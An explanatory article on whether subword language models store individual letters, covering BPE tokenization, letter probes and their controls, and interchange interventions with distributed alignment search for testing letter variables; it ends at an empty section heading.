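# Testing whether subword language models encode individual characters by swapping hidden states

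## Subword tokens and what classifiers read from them

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. For most language models, a separate program called the tokenizer first cuts the text into subword tokens, which are often several characters long, and the model receives each token as one indivisible symbol. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, which receives the word "strawberry" as the three tokens "str", "aw" and "berry". The symbol for "berry" does not itself indicate that "berry" contains two r's.

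Many models can still spell out their tokens when asked, so they must have learned which letters the tokens contain. Since about 2021, researchers have been trying to find out where a model stores this knowledge and whether it uses it. Much of the early evidence came from classifiers that predict letters from a model's internal vectors. Because of doubts about what such classifiers prove, researchers also use a second approach, in which they change the vectors and observe the effect on the output.

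### From text to vectors

The usual way to build a tokenizer is byte-pair encoding (BPE). It starts from single characters, finds the pair of neighbouring symbols that occurs most often in a large body of text, joins that pair into a new symbol, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the chosen size. It saves the merges in order as a list of rules. To tokenize new text, the program splits it into characters and applies the rules in the same order.

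*How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (Sato and Sasano, 2026) gives a small example. Suppose the list begins with the merges (_, a), (b, c), (c, d) and (_a, b), and has (bc, d) further down, where the underscore stands for the space before a word. The string "_abcd" starts as five symbols. The first rule joins the space to the a, and the second joins b to c. The next two rules don't apply, because b and c are already inside "bc". The later rule (bc, d) then joins "bc" to d, which leaves the tokens "_a" and "bcd". If (c, d) came before (b, c) in the list, the same string would be split into "_ab" and "cd".

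Real tokenizers split words in the same slightly arbitrary way. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, give examples from the GPT models' tokenizer. With a space before it, "dictionary" is a single token. Without the space, it becomes "d" and "ictionary". The plural after a space becomes "diction" and "aries", and the misspelling "dicionary" becomes "d", "icion" and "ary". Small variations on one word thus give the model sequences with almost no tokens in common.

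The tokenizer gives the model a number for each token, which is the token's position in the vocabulary. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 entries. The model uses this number to look up the token's embedding, a row in a table. In a model such as RoBERTa-Large, each embedding is a vector of 1,024 numbers. The rows start out random, and training adjusts them until the model predicts text well. Training does not use the token's spelling. *Models In a Spelling Bee* (Itzhak and Levy, 2021) describes the token as a discrete symbol "with no internal structure".

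The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a new vector, called a hidden state, for every token position, using the previous layer's vectors at that position and at others. The token "berry" always has the same embedding, but its hidden state at the tenth layer depends on the surrounding text. Information about a token's letters could therefore be present in its embedding or appear only at a later layer.

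### Probes on embeddings

A probe is a classifier trained to predict a property from an embedding or a hidden state while the language model stays fixed. Kaushal and Mahowald trained 26 probes per model, one for each letter of the alphabet. Each probe received only a token's embedding and predicted whether its letter occurs anywhere in the token. The probes were multilayer perceptrons, small neural networks that can pick up non-linear patterns. Half of the examples for each letter contained it, so random guessing scores about 50. Words with the same dictionary form, such as "walk" and "walked", were kept together in either the training set or the test set, so that a probe could not rely on having seen a related word in training.

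Kaushal and Mahowald reported their best results for GPT-J, an open six-billion-parameter model from 2021. The probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale of 0 to 100, was 93.70 for GPT-J and lower for the smaller GPT-2 and BERT. The same kind of probe scored near 50 when given random vectors instead of embeddings.

The figure of 93.70 is probably too high. Kaushal and Mahowald describe it as an average over all 26 letters, but that is hard to reconcile with their results for u, a, o and e, which are between 83 and 86. Sato and Sasano attribute the figure to the letter z alone. In their own version of the test, accuracy for GPT-J over the whole alphabet was 88.0%. They also noticed that a probe can gain a few points just by telling long tokens from short ones, because long tokens are more likely to contain any given letter and embeddings carry information about length.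 When they matched lengths between the two classes, accuracy for GPT-J fell to 84.0%.

| Model | F1, Kaushal and Mahowald | Accuracy, Sato and Sasano | Accuracy with token lengths matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 93.70 | 88.0 | 84.0 |
| GPT-2 | 84.25 | 79.4 | 75.5 |
| BERT-base-uncased | 77.48 | 69.1 | 67.1 |

The corrected scores are still far above chance for the larger models, and the ranking of the models survives.

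Itzhak and Levy had already tested whether embeddings encode a token's full spelling, rather than just the presence of a letter. Their probe, SpellingBee, is a small character-level language model that receives one embedding and writes out the token letter by letter. They trained it on 32,000 tokens from a model's vocabulary, tested it on 1,000 others, and averaged the results over ten random splits. It spelled 31.8% of the held-out tokens without a mistake from the embeddings of RoBERTa-Large, 32.9% from GPT2-Medium and 40.9% from AraBERT-Large, an Arabic model. It spelled none from random vectors. Part of this success came from related words in the training set, since a probe trained on "dog" can spell "dogs" more easily. When Itzhak and Levy removed each test token's nearest neighbours and all words with the same dictionary form from the training set, the scores fell to 17.7%, 16.5% and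 19.5%, respectively.

### Later letters and higher layers

These early results concern older models and examine only the embedding. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) examined each letter position separately in four newer models of around seven billion parameters (LLaMA3-8B, Gemma-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Amber-6.7B). They used only single tokens that begin a word and consist of at least five lowercase letters. They first checked that the models could spell. With a few worked examples in the prompt, LLaMA3-8B spelled 94.41% of its tokens perfectly, and Amber, the weakest, spelled 58.86%.

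They then trained one probe for each of the first five positions, with the 26 letters as possible answers. The probes had to be non-linear because linear ones could not extract the letters from the embeddings. In three of the four models, the probe predicted the first letter correctly more than 80% of the time. Accuracy fell with each later position, and the gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's spelling accuracy widened. The probes recovered much less from Amber's embeddings, even for the first letter.

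This is compatible with the older findings. A vector that encoded a token's letters but not their order would provide all that Kaushal and Mahowald's probes require, but would be of little use to a probe that must name the fourth letter.

If the later letters are hard to find in the embedding, the model may assemble them in higher layers. Hiraoka and Inui therefore trained the same kind of probe on the hidden states of every layer. To predict the third letter of "token", they gave the model a prompt that ends in the word followed by "t o", and read the state at that last "o", where the model is about to write "k". In most models, accuracy was fair in the early layers and fell in the middle layers. It then jumped at a layer they call the breakthrough, about 45% of the way up in LLaMA3-8B, and was almost perfect near the top. In three of the four models, the breakthrough falls at the layer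 where attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions, is most strongly directed at the token to be spelled.

Hiraoka and Inui conclude that models reconstruct the later letters in their middle and upper layers. That may well be right, but the probe results support a narrower claim. Close to the output, at the position from which the model is about to write a letter, a probe should do about as well as the model itself, because the hidden state there already determines the next symbol. The earlier letters are also in the context, and after "t o k" much of the rest can be guessed. The experiment does not cover the hidden states at the token's own position, so it does not show whether "k" is present there at, say, the fifth layer, before any spelling begins. That is the most useful place to know about for changing a letter inside a token.

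In the same work, Hiraoka and Inui also intervened on the model by switching off the 100 neurons in LLaMA3-8B that contributed most to each letter position. Spelling worsened only modestly when they switched off the neurons for the first two letters, and more when they switched off those for the third letter or later. This shows that certain neurons matter for spelling, but it does not link any of them to a particular letter.

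### How training produces letter knowledge

Kaushal and Mahowald had already suggested one way models could learn the letters in their tokens. They estimated that a large corpus should contain more than 200 different tokenizations of a long word like "dictionary", counting its inflections and misspellings. Knowing how the tokens are spelled would help a model treat all of these as one word. Kaushal and Mahowald tested this idea by training simple word vectors on text in which some words were split at random. The probe's score rose slightly, from 63.23 to 66.00, when 5% of the words were split this way, but fell below 63.23 at 50%.

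Sato and Sasano studied this more systematically by training small models from scratch on altered text and checking which alterations removed letter information from the embeddings. They trained their main model, a 12-layer version of nanoGPT, on about 13 billion tokens of English web text. With ordinary text, the letter-presence probe scored 66.7% overall, 80.4% for tokens of up to three characters, and 62.3% for tokens of seven or more.

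In one altered corpus, they replaced each vocabulary item with a fixed random string. This preserves grammar and word order but breaks the link between how a word looks and what it means. The probe's score dropped to 53.8%. In another corpus, they replaced each letter at random every time it occurred, so two instances of "she" no longer matched. They expected 50% because nothing about English spelling remains, but they got 58.2%. When they used whole words as tokens instead of BPE, both corpora gave 50.0%.

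The tokenizer itself must therefore provide information about letters, and it does so through its merge rules. If the rule that joins b to c has high priority, a token boundary will seldom fall between those letters, so tokens that end in b will seldom come right before tokens that begin with c. A model trained to predict the next token learns such regularities, and its embeddings reflect them. Sato and Sasano confirmed this with a tokenizer whose rules they set by hand. The probe reached 62.4% on random letters. When they replaced the resulting tokens with random ones of the same length, which destroys the pattern at the boundaries, it fell to 50.1%.

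Spelling conventions add to this. With a tokenizer that cuts words into three-letter pieces ("ent", "erp", "ris", "e"), the probe did no better than chance on pieces that begin a word but reached 80.3% on later pieces, where the preceding piece limits what can come next. Meaning and grammar also contribute. In the model with whole-word tokens, the probe scored 61.2%. Its score fell by 3 to 4 points when Sato and Sasano stripped endings such as "-s" and "-ly" from the training text, and by about as much when the words in the test set did not share the target letter's immediate neighbour with those in the training set.

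These are small models trained only on English. Sato and Sasano also left word lists and spelled-out words in the corpus, and a large model might learn a lot from them.

### How well current models handle letters

Probes measure what a classifier can extract, but the models' own ability to work with letters is uneven. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models of 2 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma4-31B. Several were close to perfect at telling whether a string contains a given letter. On stating how many characters a string has, the Qwen3.5 family improved from 69.8% at 2 billion parameters to 95.8% at 27 billion. But the best model scored only 6.75% on returning the characters between two given offsets in a document of 200 to 500 words. That task also requires counting over thousands of characters, so the low score is weaker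 evidence about letters inside tokens than it might seem.

*CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) is the better source for positions inside a single word, although the seven models it tested date from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4o counted the occurrences of a letter correctly in 89.45% of cases and found the index of its first occurrence in 64.65%. The averages over all seven models were 77.34% and 43.64%. Smaller models do worse still. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma counted letters with accuracy close to the one-in-three rate of random guessing.

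 The Qwen and Gemma models in that 2026 paper mostly gave one fixed answer, typically "1", whatever the word.

Results on both benchmarks suggest that tokenization makes letters harder for models to identify. Uzan and Pinter found that models locate a letter less reliably when the token containing it is longer, but that the number of tokens in the word makes no difference. Larni and colleagues compared English words with random strings of the same length, which tokenizers cut into shorter pieces (1.9 characters per token on average, against 3.2 for English). The random strings were easier in 23 of the 25 comparisons with a significant difference. As with the probes, the presence of a letter is much easier to recover than its position.

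### What a successful probe leaves open

A probe is a trained network, so it may have learned the task instead of finding the answer in the vector. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. If the original task is to label each word in a text with one of 45 parts of speech, the control task gives each word in the vocabulary one fixed random label, so "cat" has the same label wherever it occurs. A probe can get these labels right only by memorising each word's label.

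On vectors from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones. A perceptron with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real labels, but the perceptron was nearly as accurate on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's two accuracies selectivity. In work on interventions, selectivity refers to whether changing one letter leaves the rest of the token unchanged, so "control gap" is a less confusing name for the difference. The control gap was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the perceptron. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a large gap indicates that the representation encodes the property, while a small gap is inconclusive.

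The control assumes that random labels cannot be present in the representation, so any success on them must come from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption, because a probe that had ranked as the most selective in other tests reached 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead proposes measuring the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the vectors. This measure reflects the effort of extracting the labels as well as the final accuracy.

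Random labels have a more basic problem as a control for letter probes. As Hewitt and Liang point out, a probe can learn random labels only for words that it saw in training. Words recur in running text, but a vocabulary contains each token only once. A letter probe is therefore tested only on new tokens, and random labels would leave any probe at chance, however powerful it is. Kaushal and Mahowald, like Itzhak and Levy, instead kept the real labels and used random vectors. This control shows that the embedding supplies something the probe needs, but not that it supplies the letter itself.

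Probes might instead infer letters from grammar, because word endings often mark a word's part of speech. About 12% of English words contain a y, but 85% of adverbs do, so a probe that detects adverbs will also predict y fairly well. The four tokens that Kaushal and Mahowald's y-probe was most confident about were "lly", "selectively", "subtly" and "mechanically". To measure this effect, they trained probes only on predicted parts of speech and name categories. These reached an average F1 of 61.24, against 49.68 for the control, and did best on s and y. Probes trained on the embeddings scored much higher, so grammar cannot fully explain their performance.

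Grammar, token length and the merge rules are all correlates. Token length accounted for four points for GPT-J, and I think the merge rules are the most troubling of the three.

The model trained on Sato and Sasano's corpus of random letters could learn only which tokens tend to follow which, and a probe scored 58.2% at predicting letters from that information. Such a model need not contain anything that functions as a record of spelling.

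A researcher can build a control only for a correlate they already suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) builds one for probes that predict whether a hidden state, copied into another run, will lead the model to the right answer. States from earlier positions in the chain of reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat it, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An equivalent control for letters would shuffle the labels among tokens of the same length and part of speech.

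Even a probe that reads the letter itself doesn't show that the model uses it, because the rest of the network may not use what the probe finds. Itzhak and Levy came close to showing such a case. They trained a set of embeddings to encode spelling, and a new probe recovered the spelling of 93.5% of held-out tokens. They then trained RoBERTa-Large starting from those embeddings. Within 1,000 steps, its validation loss was within 0.01 of the loss of an identical model that started from random embeddings, so the spelling information made no visible difference to prediction. However, predicting a masked word rarely depends on spelling, and the result might have been different for a task about letters.

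Rabe and colleagues built the spelling of each token permanently into the embeddings of a model with roughly 800 million parameters. The model's accuracy at counting letters rose from 12.6% to 27.4%, but its accuracy at writing words backwards stayed at zero, even though the same information was available for both tasks.

Finding out whether a model uses a letter in a given task requires changing what the vector holds and checking whether the answer changes to match. An interchange intervention does this by copying part of a hidden state from one input's run into another's.

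## How an interchange intervention tests for a letter

Suppose "cart" and "mist" are both single tokens, and a model correctly answers "r" and "s" when asked for their third letters. If the model stores the third letter in a separate part of the token's hidden state, then copying that part from the run on "mist" into the run on "cart" should change the answer for "cart" from "r" to "s". When asked for the first letter of "cart", the model should still answer "c" after the same swap.

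*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) divides this kind of test into three stages. First, the researcher writes a causal model, a small program that might explain what the network does. They then look for places in the network that could hold the program's variables. Finally, they swap the contents of those places between inputs and check whether the network's output changes as the program predicts.

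Their introductory example is a network that adds three numbers. Suppose it adds x and y, stores that sum at some location, and then adds z. For the base input (1, 2, 3), the output is 6. If the researcher replaces the contents of the location with what it holds for the source input (4, 5, 6), the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. An output of 9 would suggest that the location holds only x, and an output of 15 would suggest that it holds the sum of all three numbers. The new output is therefore evidence about what the location holds, as well as whether it affects the result.

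Probes are much less selective than interchange interventions. Geiger and colleagues compared the two methods on a BERT model trained to determine whether one sentence follows from another. Probes could recover the relation between two noun phrases at nearly every location, while interchange interventions succeeded at only a few.

### A causal model with letter variables

For questions about four-letter tokens, the causal model needs one letter variable for each position, L1 to L4, and a variable k for the queried position. It outputs the letter at position k. For "cart" and k = 3, the output is "r". If the researcher sets L3 to its value for "mist" and changes nothing else, the causal model outputs "s" for k = 3 and "c" for k = 1. The researcher derives these predictions before running any experiment on the network.

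A rival program has a single variable for the token's identity and a table of spellings. It looks up the token in the table and outputs the letter at position k. The two programs give the same answers on ordinary prompts, so spelling questions alone can't distinguish them. They differ only under intervention. The rival has no L3 to change, so the only way to make it output "s" as the third letter is to replace the identity "cart" with "mist", which also changes the first letter from "c" to "m".

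### Running the exchange

The researcher chooses a site, for instance the hidden state at the token's own position after the fifth layer, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Run the model on the source prompt, which contains "mist", and save the values at the site.
2. Run the model on the base prompt, which contains "cart", as far as the site.
3. Overwrite the site with the saved values and let the remaining layers compute as usual.
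4. Compare the model's answer with the output of the causal model after the matching change to L3.

If N stands for the network, C for the causal model and H for the site, the test for this pair is whether

N(cart; H ← H(mist)) = C(cart; L3 ← L3(mist)).

The wording of the prompt affects what the site can contain. Most current language models process text from left to right, so the hidden state at "cart" depends only on "cart" and the text before it. In "The word is cart. Its third letter is", the question comes after "cart" and can't influence that state. In "The third letter of cart is", the model could already identify the r at "cart", so the site might hold the answer to the question instead of the letters of the word.

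The same problem arises at the last position of the prompt, from which the model writes its answer. Exchanging the state there near the output will almost certainly turn "r" into "s", because it transfers the answer itself. The researcher can distinguish an answer from a stored letter by asking different questions in the two prompts. For example, the base prompt could ask for the first letter of "cart" and the source prompt for the third letter of "mist". If the site holds the answer, the exchange gives "s". If it holds only the token's third letter, the output remains "c". If it holds the position the prompt asks about, the output is "r", the third letter of "cart".

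*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, uses this design for multiple-choice questions. In some of its pairs, the base and source differ in both the position of the correct option and the letters that label the options. Moving the position into the base run should then produce a different output from moving the answer's label.

Activation patching uses the same copying operation, generally for a different purpose. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs. The model processes a clean prompt (the source), such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", then a corrupted prompt (the base), such as "The Colosseum is in", and then the corrupted prompt again with one component's values copied from the clean run. If the last run gives "Paris", that component matters for the answer.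 Researchers often repeat the third run for every component to find the important ones, without a causal model that predicts each output.

"Activation patching" and "interchange intervention" do not always mean the same thing. Some researchers also use "activation patching" for setting values to zero or adding noise. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, propose using "activation patching" for any intervention on hidden vectors, and "interchange intervention" only when the new values come from a run on another input.

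### Interchange intervention accuracy

A single successful pair proves little, so researchers run many. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which the network and the causal model agree:

accuracy = (1/n) × Σ match(b, s)

Here n is the number of pairs of a base b and a source s, and match(b, s) is 1 if N(b; H ← H(s)) = C(b; L3 ← L3(s)) and 0 otherwise.

Mueller and colleagues applied this measure to the carried 1 in addition. The base "17+25=" requires a carry and the source "30+47=" does not. If a researcher copies only the carry from the source into the base, a network that adds as people do on paper should answer 32 instead of 42. Any other answer counts as a failure, including 77, the correct sum for the source.

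Accuracy depends heavily on the choice of pairs. The third letter of "bird" is also r, so with "bird" as the source, the causal model predicts no change, and a swap that does nothing would pass. If the base and source are always identical, the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy on the task, as Geiger and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstraction*. The 2021 work therefore gave special weight to "impactful" pairs, for which the causal model's output changes. For letters, these are the pairs whose target letters differ.

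An average also doesn't show which examples the causal model holds for. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues took 1,000 examples and tried all one million ordered pairs. They linked two examples only if the exchange worked in both directions, then searched for the largest group in which every example was linked to every other. Within such a group, the causal model correctly predicts every exchange at the site. If a similar search for letters found a group consisting mostly of common short words, the result would apply only to those words.

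When the agreement is complete, for all inputs and all the interventions in question, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, express the condition roughly as

τ(N(x; I ← i)) = C(τ(x); τ(I ← i)),

where τ translates the network's values into those of the causal model. Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same outcome as translating first and intervening on the causal model. The condition always refers to an alignment, which assigns each variable to a site. As *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) also makes clear, a claim that a network implements a program holds only relative to such an alignment.

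### Exchanging part of a hidden state

The simplest exchange replaces the token's entire hidden state. In an early layer, this is almost the same as replacing the word, and right after the embedding table it is exactly the same. The model will answer "s" for the third letter, as the letter program predicts, but it will also answer "m" for the first. The rival program with the table of spellings predicts both answers, so a whole-state exchange in an early layer cannot distinguish stored letters from token identity, however high its accuracy on the third letter.

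Mueller and colleagues found a similar limitation in their multiple-choice task. Swapping the full vector worked for a variable at some layers but did poorly on average, because the same vector contained both variables.

The researcher therefore has to exchange only part of the state. Choosing individual neurons (single entries of the vector) may fail even when the information is neatly separated. Geiger and colleagues (2023) show why with a tiny network that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs "true" only if both are 1. Its weights rotate the two inputs by 20 degrees to produce a hidden state of two numbers, and the output is "true" if those numbers add up to more than 1.8.

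For the inputs (0, 1), the hidden state is about (−0.34, 0.94). For (1, 1), it is about (0.60, 1.28). Replacing the first input in (0, 1) with its value from (1, 1) should change the output to "true". But copying the first neuron's value between the hidden states gives (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54, so the output stays "false". If the researcher first rotates both states back by 20 degrees, each input has its own coordinate, and copying the first coordinate changes the output to "true".

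A distributed interchange intervention carries out this rotation before exchanging anything. If u is the hidden state for the base and v the state for the source, the new state is

R⁻¹(P₀Ru + P₁Rv).

R rotates a state into new coordinates, P₁ keeps the coordinates assigned to the third letter, P₀ keeps all the others, and R⁻¹ rotates the result back. Equivalently, the new state is u + QᵀQ(v − u), where u is the base state, v is the source state, and the rows of Q are the directions assigned to the letter. This moves the base state towards the source state only along those directions.

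The formula extends to several sources at once, with a separate set of coordinates for each letter. A researcher could replace the first-letter coordinates of "cart" with those of "mist" and its third-letter coordinates with those of "land", then check whether the model spells "cart" as m, a, n, t.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the rotation R by gradient descent while the network and the causal model stay fixed. The loss is the cross-entropy between the network's output after an exchange and the output that the causal model predicts. The researcher still has to choose the layer, the position and the number of directions, although a later variant, boundless DAS, also learns the number. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) used boundless DAS in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*. Interchange intervention training, the subject of *Inducing Causal Structure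 for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), uses a similar objective to train the network itself.

DAS can find structure that a search over neurons misses. The 2023 work includes a small network that receives four objects and determines whether the first two and the last two either both match or both differ. DAS located both intermediate comparisons with up to 100% accuracy, while the best groups of neurons in a brute-force search reached only 60%, where chance is 50%.

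### What the test assumes

The model must be able to do the task, because otherwise there is no correct computation to locate. Mueller and colleagues discarded every pair in which the model answered either input wrongly. This can remove much of the data. At Amber's spelling accuracy of about 59%, only about 35% of random pairs would remain. The result would then apply only to tokens the model spells well, which it may store differently from the rest.

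The exchange must also be made at the right site. Once attention has copied the letters from the token to later positions, changing the token's own state is too late to affect the output, so an exchange may work at the fifth layer but fail at the twentieth. Researchers usually search many sites for the best one. For the carry variable in Llama-3.1 8B, Mueller and colleagues report that DAS averaged 54% accuracy across layers and reached 65% at the best layer. The highest score among many sites is partly luck and overstates that site's accuracy, so researchers should choose the site on one set of pairs and report its accuracy on another.

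The test also assumes that the network stores the third letter separately from the others. It might instead store "art" as a unit, since many words end that way. No part of the state would then hold the r alone, and exchanging L3 would fail. That failure would be correct evidence against this causal model, but it would not show that the network lacks information about the letters. DAS further assumes that the letter lies along fixed directions, so it can miss letters stored non-linearly.

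Finally, the altered state must be one that the rest of the network can process. When values come from a real source, each component receives a value it would take on some actual input. This advantage is lost when the researcher combines parts of two states. Giving "cart" the third letter of "mist" produces "cast", which is a word. The reverse swap produces "mirt", and the model has probably never needed a hidden state for that string.

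Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting a prompt: replacing a key word with a similar word of the same token length, and adding strong random noise to the key word's embedding. When they looked for the layers at which GPT-2 XL recalls facts, the peak effect was two to five times higher with noise than with replacement. In a different task, noise made one attention head look harmful even though earlier work had found it helpful. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into unusual states that its mechanisms cannot handle, and they recommend replacement. Exchanging states between "cart" and "mist" follows that advice in that the states come from real words, but combining them may still produce a state the model would not normally reach.

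### Why one-letter pairs are scarce

"Cast" seems an ideal source for "cart" because the two differ only in the third letter, which keeps the disturbance small. Such minimal pairs are hard to collect because changing a letter often changes the tokenization, as with "dictionary" and "dicionary". The base and source then have different numbers of positions, and there is no obvious place to copy the source's state to.

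The shortage is severe. There are about 11.9 million possible strings of five lowercase letters, and GPT-4's vocabulary would cover less than 1% of them even if every entry were such a string. Real words are not spread evenly over the possible strings, and some, like "cart", have several neighbours. But those neighbours are a small and unusual sample of the vocabulary, and they do not provide every letter at every position.

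If most of the available pairs contrast r with s, DAS may find a direction that only distinguishes those two letters, but a letter variable needs to take all 26 values. Mueller and colleagues argue more generally that the choice of source inputs largely defines the task.

Minimal pairs also have a weakness. "Cart" and "cast" have the same first letter, so asking the model for that letter after the exchange cannot show whether the whole word has changed. "Mist" is a more demanding source here because it differs from "cart" in three of its four letters. A good set of pairs needs both kinds, because close pairs keep disturbance low and distant pairs expose unwanted changes.

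### Controls

Even when an exchange produces the predicted letter, other explanations remain possible. The table lists a control for each of the main ones.

| Control | With "cart" as the base | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sources that share the target letter | Use "bird" as the source; the answer should remain "r" | Any foreign material at the site disturbs the answer |
| Random subspaces of equal size | Exchange the same number of randomly chosen directions | Any exchange of this size changes the letter |
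| Networks with random weights | Train the rotation on an untrained copy of the model | The search itself creates the effect |
| Held-out tokens | Test on "cart" and "mist" after training on other words | The rotation has memorised particular tokens |
| Pairs matched for length and frequency | Use four-letter sources that are about as common as "cart" | The exchange transfers length or familiarity |
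| Rival causal models | Score other programs on the same pairs | A different program predicts the outputs equally well |
| Questions about other letters and meaning | Ask for the first letter and what a cart is for | The exchange replaces the whole word |

Random subspaces are a weak control when the learned subspace is small. On average, k random directions in a state of width d capture k/d of the squared difference between two states. With 64 directions out of 4,096, that is 1.6%, so swapping them will usually do nothing. The control then shows that the direction of the change matters, but it cannot show that the trained directions encode a letter, because only the trained directions were chosen by a search.

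Networks with random weights provide a more direct control for the search. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks that performed at chance on their matching task. The search failed in small networks, but its accuracy rose as they made the hidden layer orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, because a large random network contains many accidental mechanisms that the search can exploit. It is unclear how this result applies to language models, whose hidden states are usually no wider than their embeddings. Researchers studying letters therefore need to run this control on the model they examine.

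Held-out tokens matter because a rotation can easily memorise its training words. Sixty-four directions in a state of width 4,096 require more than 260,000 numbers, fitted to perhaps a few thousand words. The DAS accuracies in the 2023 work were measured on the rotations' training data. *MIB* is stricter, since its private test set for a task about names uses names and objects that appear in neither the training data nor the public test set. As with probes, related words such as "cart" and "carts" should be on the same side of the split.

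Matching for length can create another problem if every pair consists of four-letter words, such as "cart" and "mist". The third letter is then always the second-to-last letter, so a causal model with a variable for the second-to-last letter makes the same predictions as one with L3. Matching length within each pair but varying it between pairs avoids this. In "plane", for example, the third letter is a and the second-to-last is n.

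Testing a second causal model can change the interpretation of even a perfect score. In another experiment, Geiger and colleagues examined a BERT model that compared sentences differing in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". Their causal model had a variable for whether the first word implies the second, and DAS found a subspace for it with 100% accuracy. They then trained a second rotation inside that subspace and found that it divided into parts holding the identities of the two words, with up to 98% accuracy, so the subspace stored the words rather than the relation between them. Likewise, a subspace that passes every test for a token's third letter could hold the token's identity instead.

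Trinley and colleagues compared rival causal models from the start in their study of how language models choose pronouns. A language model might choose the pronoun the text gave for a person, the most recent pronoun, or the stereotypical one for the person's job. They built datasets to separate these three causal models, trained a rotation for each, froze the rotations and tested each one on every dataset. In Gemma-2 9B, the rotation for recency scored 99% on the dataset that isolates recency, and 12% and 0% on the others. The other two rotations tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets, so they probably isolated largely the same subspace. The equivalent test for letters is to train a rotation for the third letter and test it on the first, second and fourth letters.

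After a successful exchange, the model spells "cart" as c, a, s, t. The exchange may have changed one stored letter, or it may have moved the hidden state close to that of the token "cast". Spelling questions have the same answers in both cases, so a question about meaning is needed to distinguish them. If the model still describes a vehicle with wheels, the exchange changed the letter without changing the word. If it describes the actors in a film, the exchange was not selective.

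### Scoring 200 invented pairs

Suppose a researcher has 200 pairs of tokens, with the two tokens in each pair differing in both their first and third letters, and the model answers the questions about them correctly before any exchange. After each exchange, the researcher takes whichever of the 26 letters has the highest score as the model's answer.

| Exchange (invented results) | Third letter becomes the source's | First letter remains the base's |
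|---|---|---|
| Learned subspace | 124 (62%) | 176 (88%) |
| Random subspace of equal size | 2 (1%) | 199 (99.5%) |
| Whole early hidden state | 198 (99%) | 1 (0.5%) |

If the model chose a letter at random, it would match the source in 1 of 26 cases, or about 7.7 of the 200 pairs, with a standard deviation of 2.7. The learned subspace scores far above this, but chance is a low baseline. A score of 20 would be more than four standard deviations above chance, even though the causal model would be wrong for nine pairs out of ten.

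An exchange that has no effect scores zero rather than the chance rate of one in 26, because the model still answers with the base's letter, which always differs from the source's. The random subspace scores close to zero. One in 26 is the score expected if the exchange made the model answer with a random letter. Some letters are also more common than others, so a constant answer can score higher. If 30 of the 200 sources had "a" as their third letter, a model that always answered "a" after an exchange would score 15%.

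The whole-state exchange has the highest accuracy on the third letter but is the least informative, because it also changes the first letter almost every time. Exchanging the learned subspace counts as a clean exchange of one letter only if both answers are right for the same pair. The totals in the table only show that this happened for between 100 and 124 pairs, so the researcher should count those pairs directly.

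If the model kept the base's letter in 60 of the 76 failures and gave an unrelated letter in the other 16, the main problem would be that the exchange was too weak or missed part of the letter's encoding. The opposite split would suggest that the exchange damaged the hidden state.

### Accuracy and logit difference

Accuracy records only which letter has the highest score. The scores themselves, called logits, are the numbers that the model computes for each possible next token before converting them into probabilities. For "cart" and "mist", the logit difference (LD) is the logit of "s" minus the logit of "r". Zhang and Nanda normalise the effect of an exchange as

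(LD after the exchange − LD for the base) / (LD for the source − LD for the base).

A value of 0 means the exchange had no effect, and 1 means the preference for "s" over "r" is as strong as in the source run. Suppose the difference is −6 for "cart", 4 for "mist" and −1 after the exchange. The normalised effect is 5/10, or 0.5. The model still answers "r", so the pair counts as a failure when scored by accuracy, even though the exchange moved the difference halfway to its value in the source run.

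Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference for locating components because it registers such partial effects and can detect components that work against the correct answer, which probability can miss. In their test on GPT-2 small with replaced words, probability flagged only one of the two heads that push against the right name, while logit difference flagged both.

However, logit difference compares only two letters. If the exchange damages the state and the model now outputs "e", the difference between "s" and "r" can still suggest that the intervention worked well. Accuracy counts that output as an error. It also matches the claim under test more closely, since the causal model predicts a letter rather than a shift in preference.

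Mueller and colleagues use a ratio of logit differences to find the parts of a network that matter for a task, citing Zhang and Nanda's recommendation. To test whether a site holds a particular variable, they use interchange intervention accuracy in every task except the one about names, where they compare the network's logits with values that the causal model predicts. For a letter, accuracy is the natural main measure. Logit difference is most useful when accuracy is near zero, because it can distinguish a site that has no influence on the letter from one that holds part of it.

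## T5-small trained to keep each letter in its own slot

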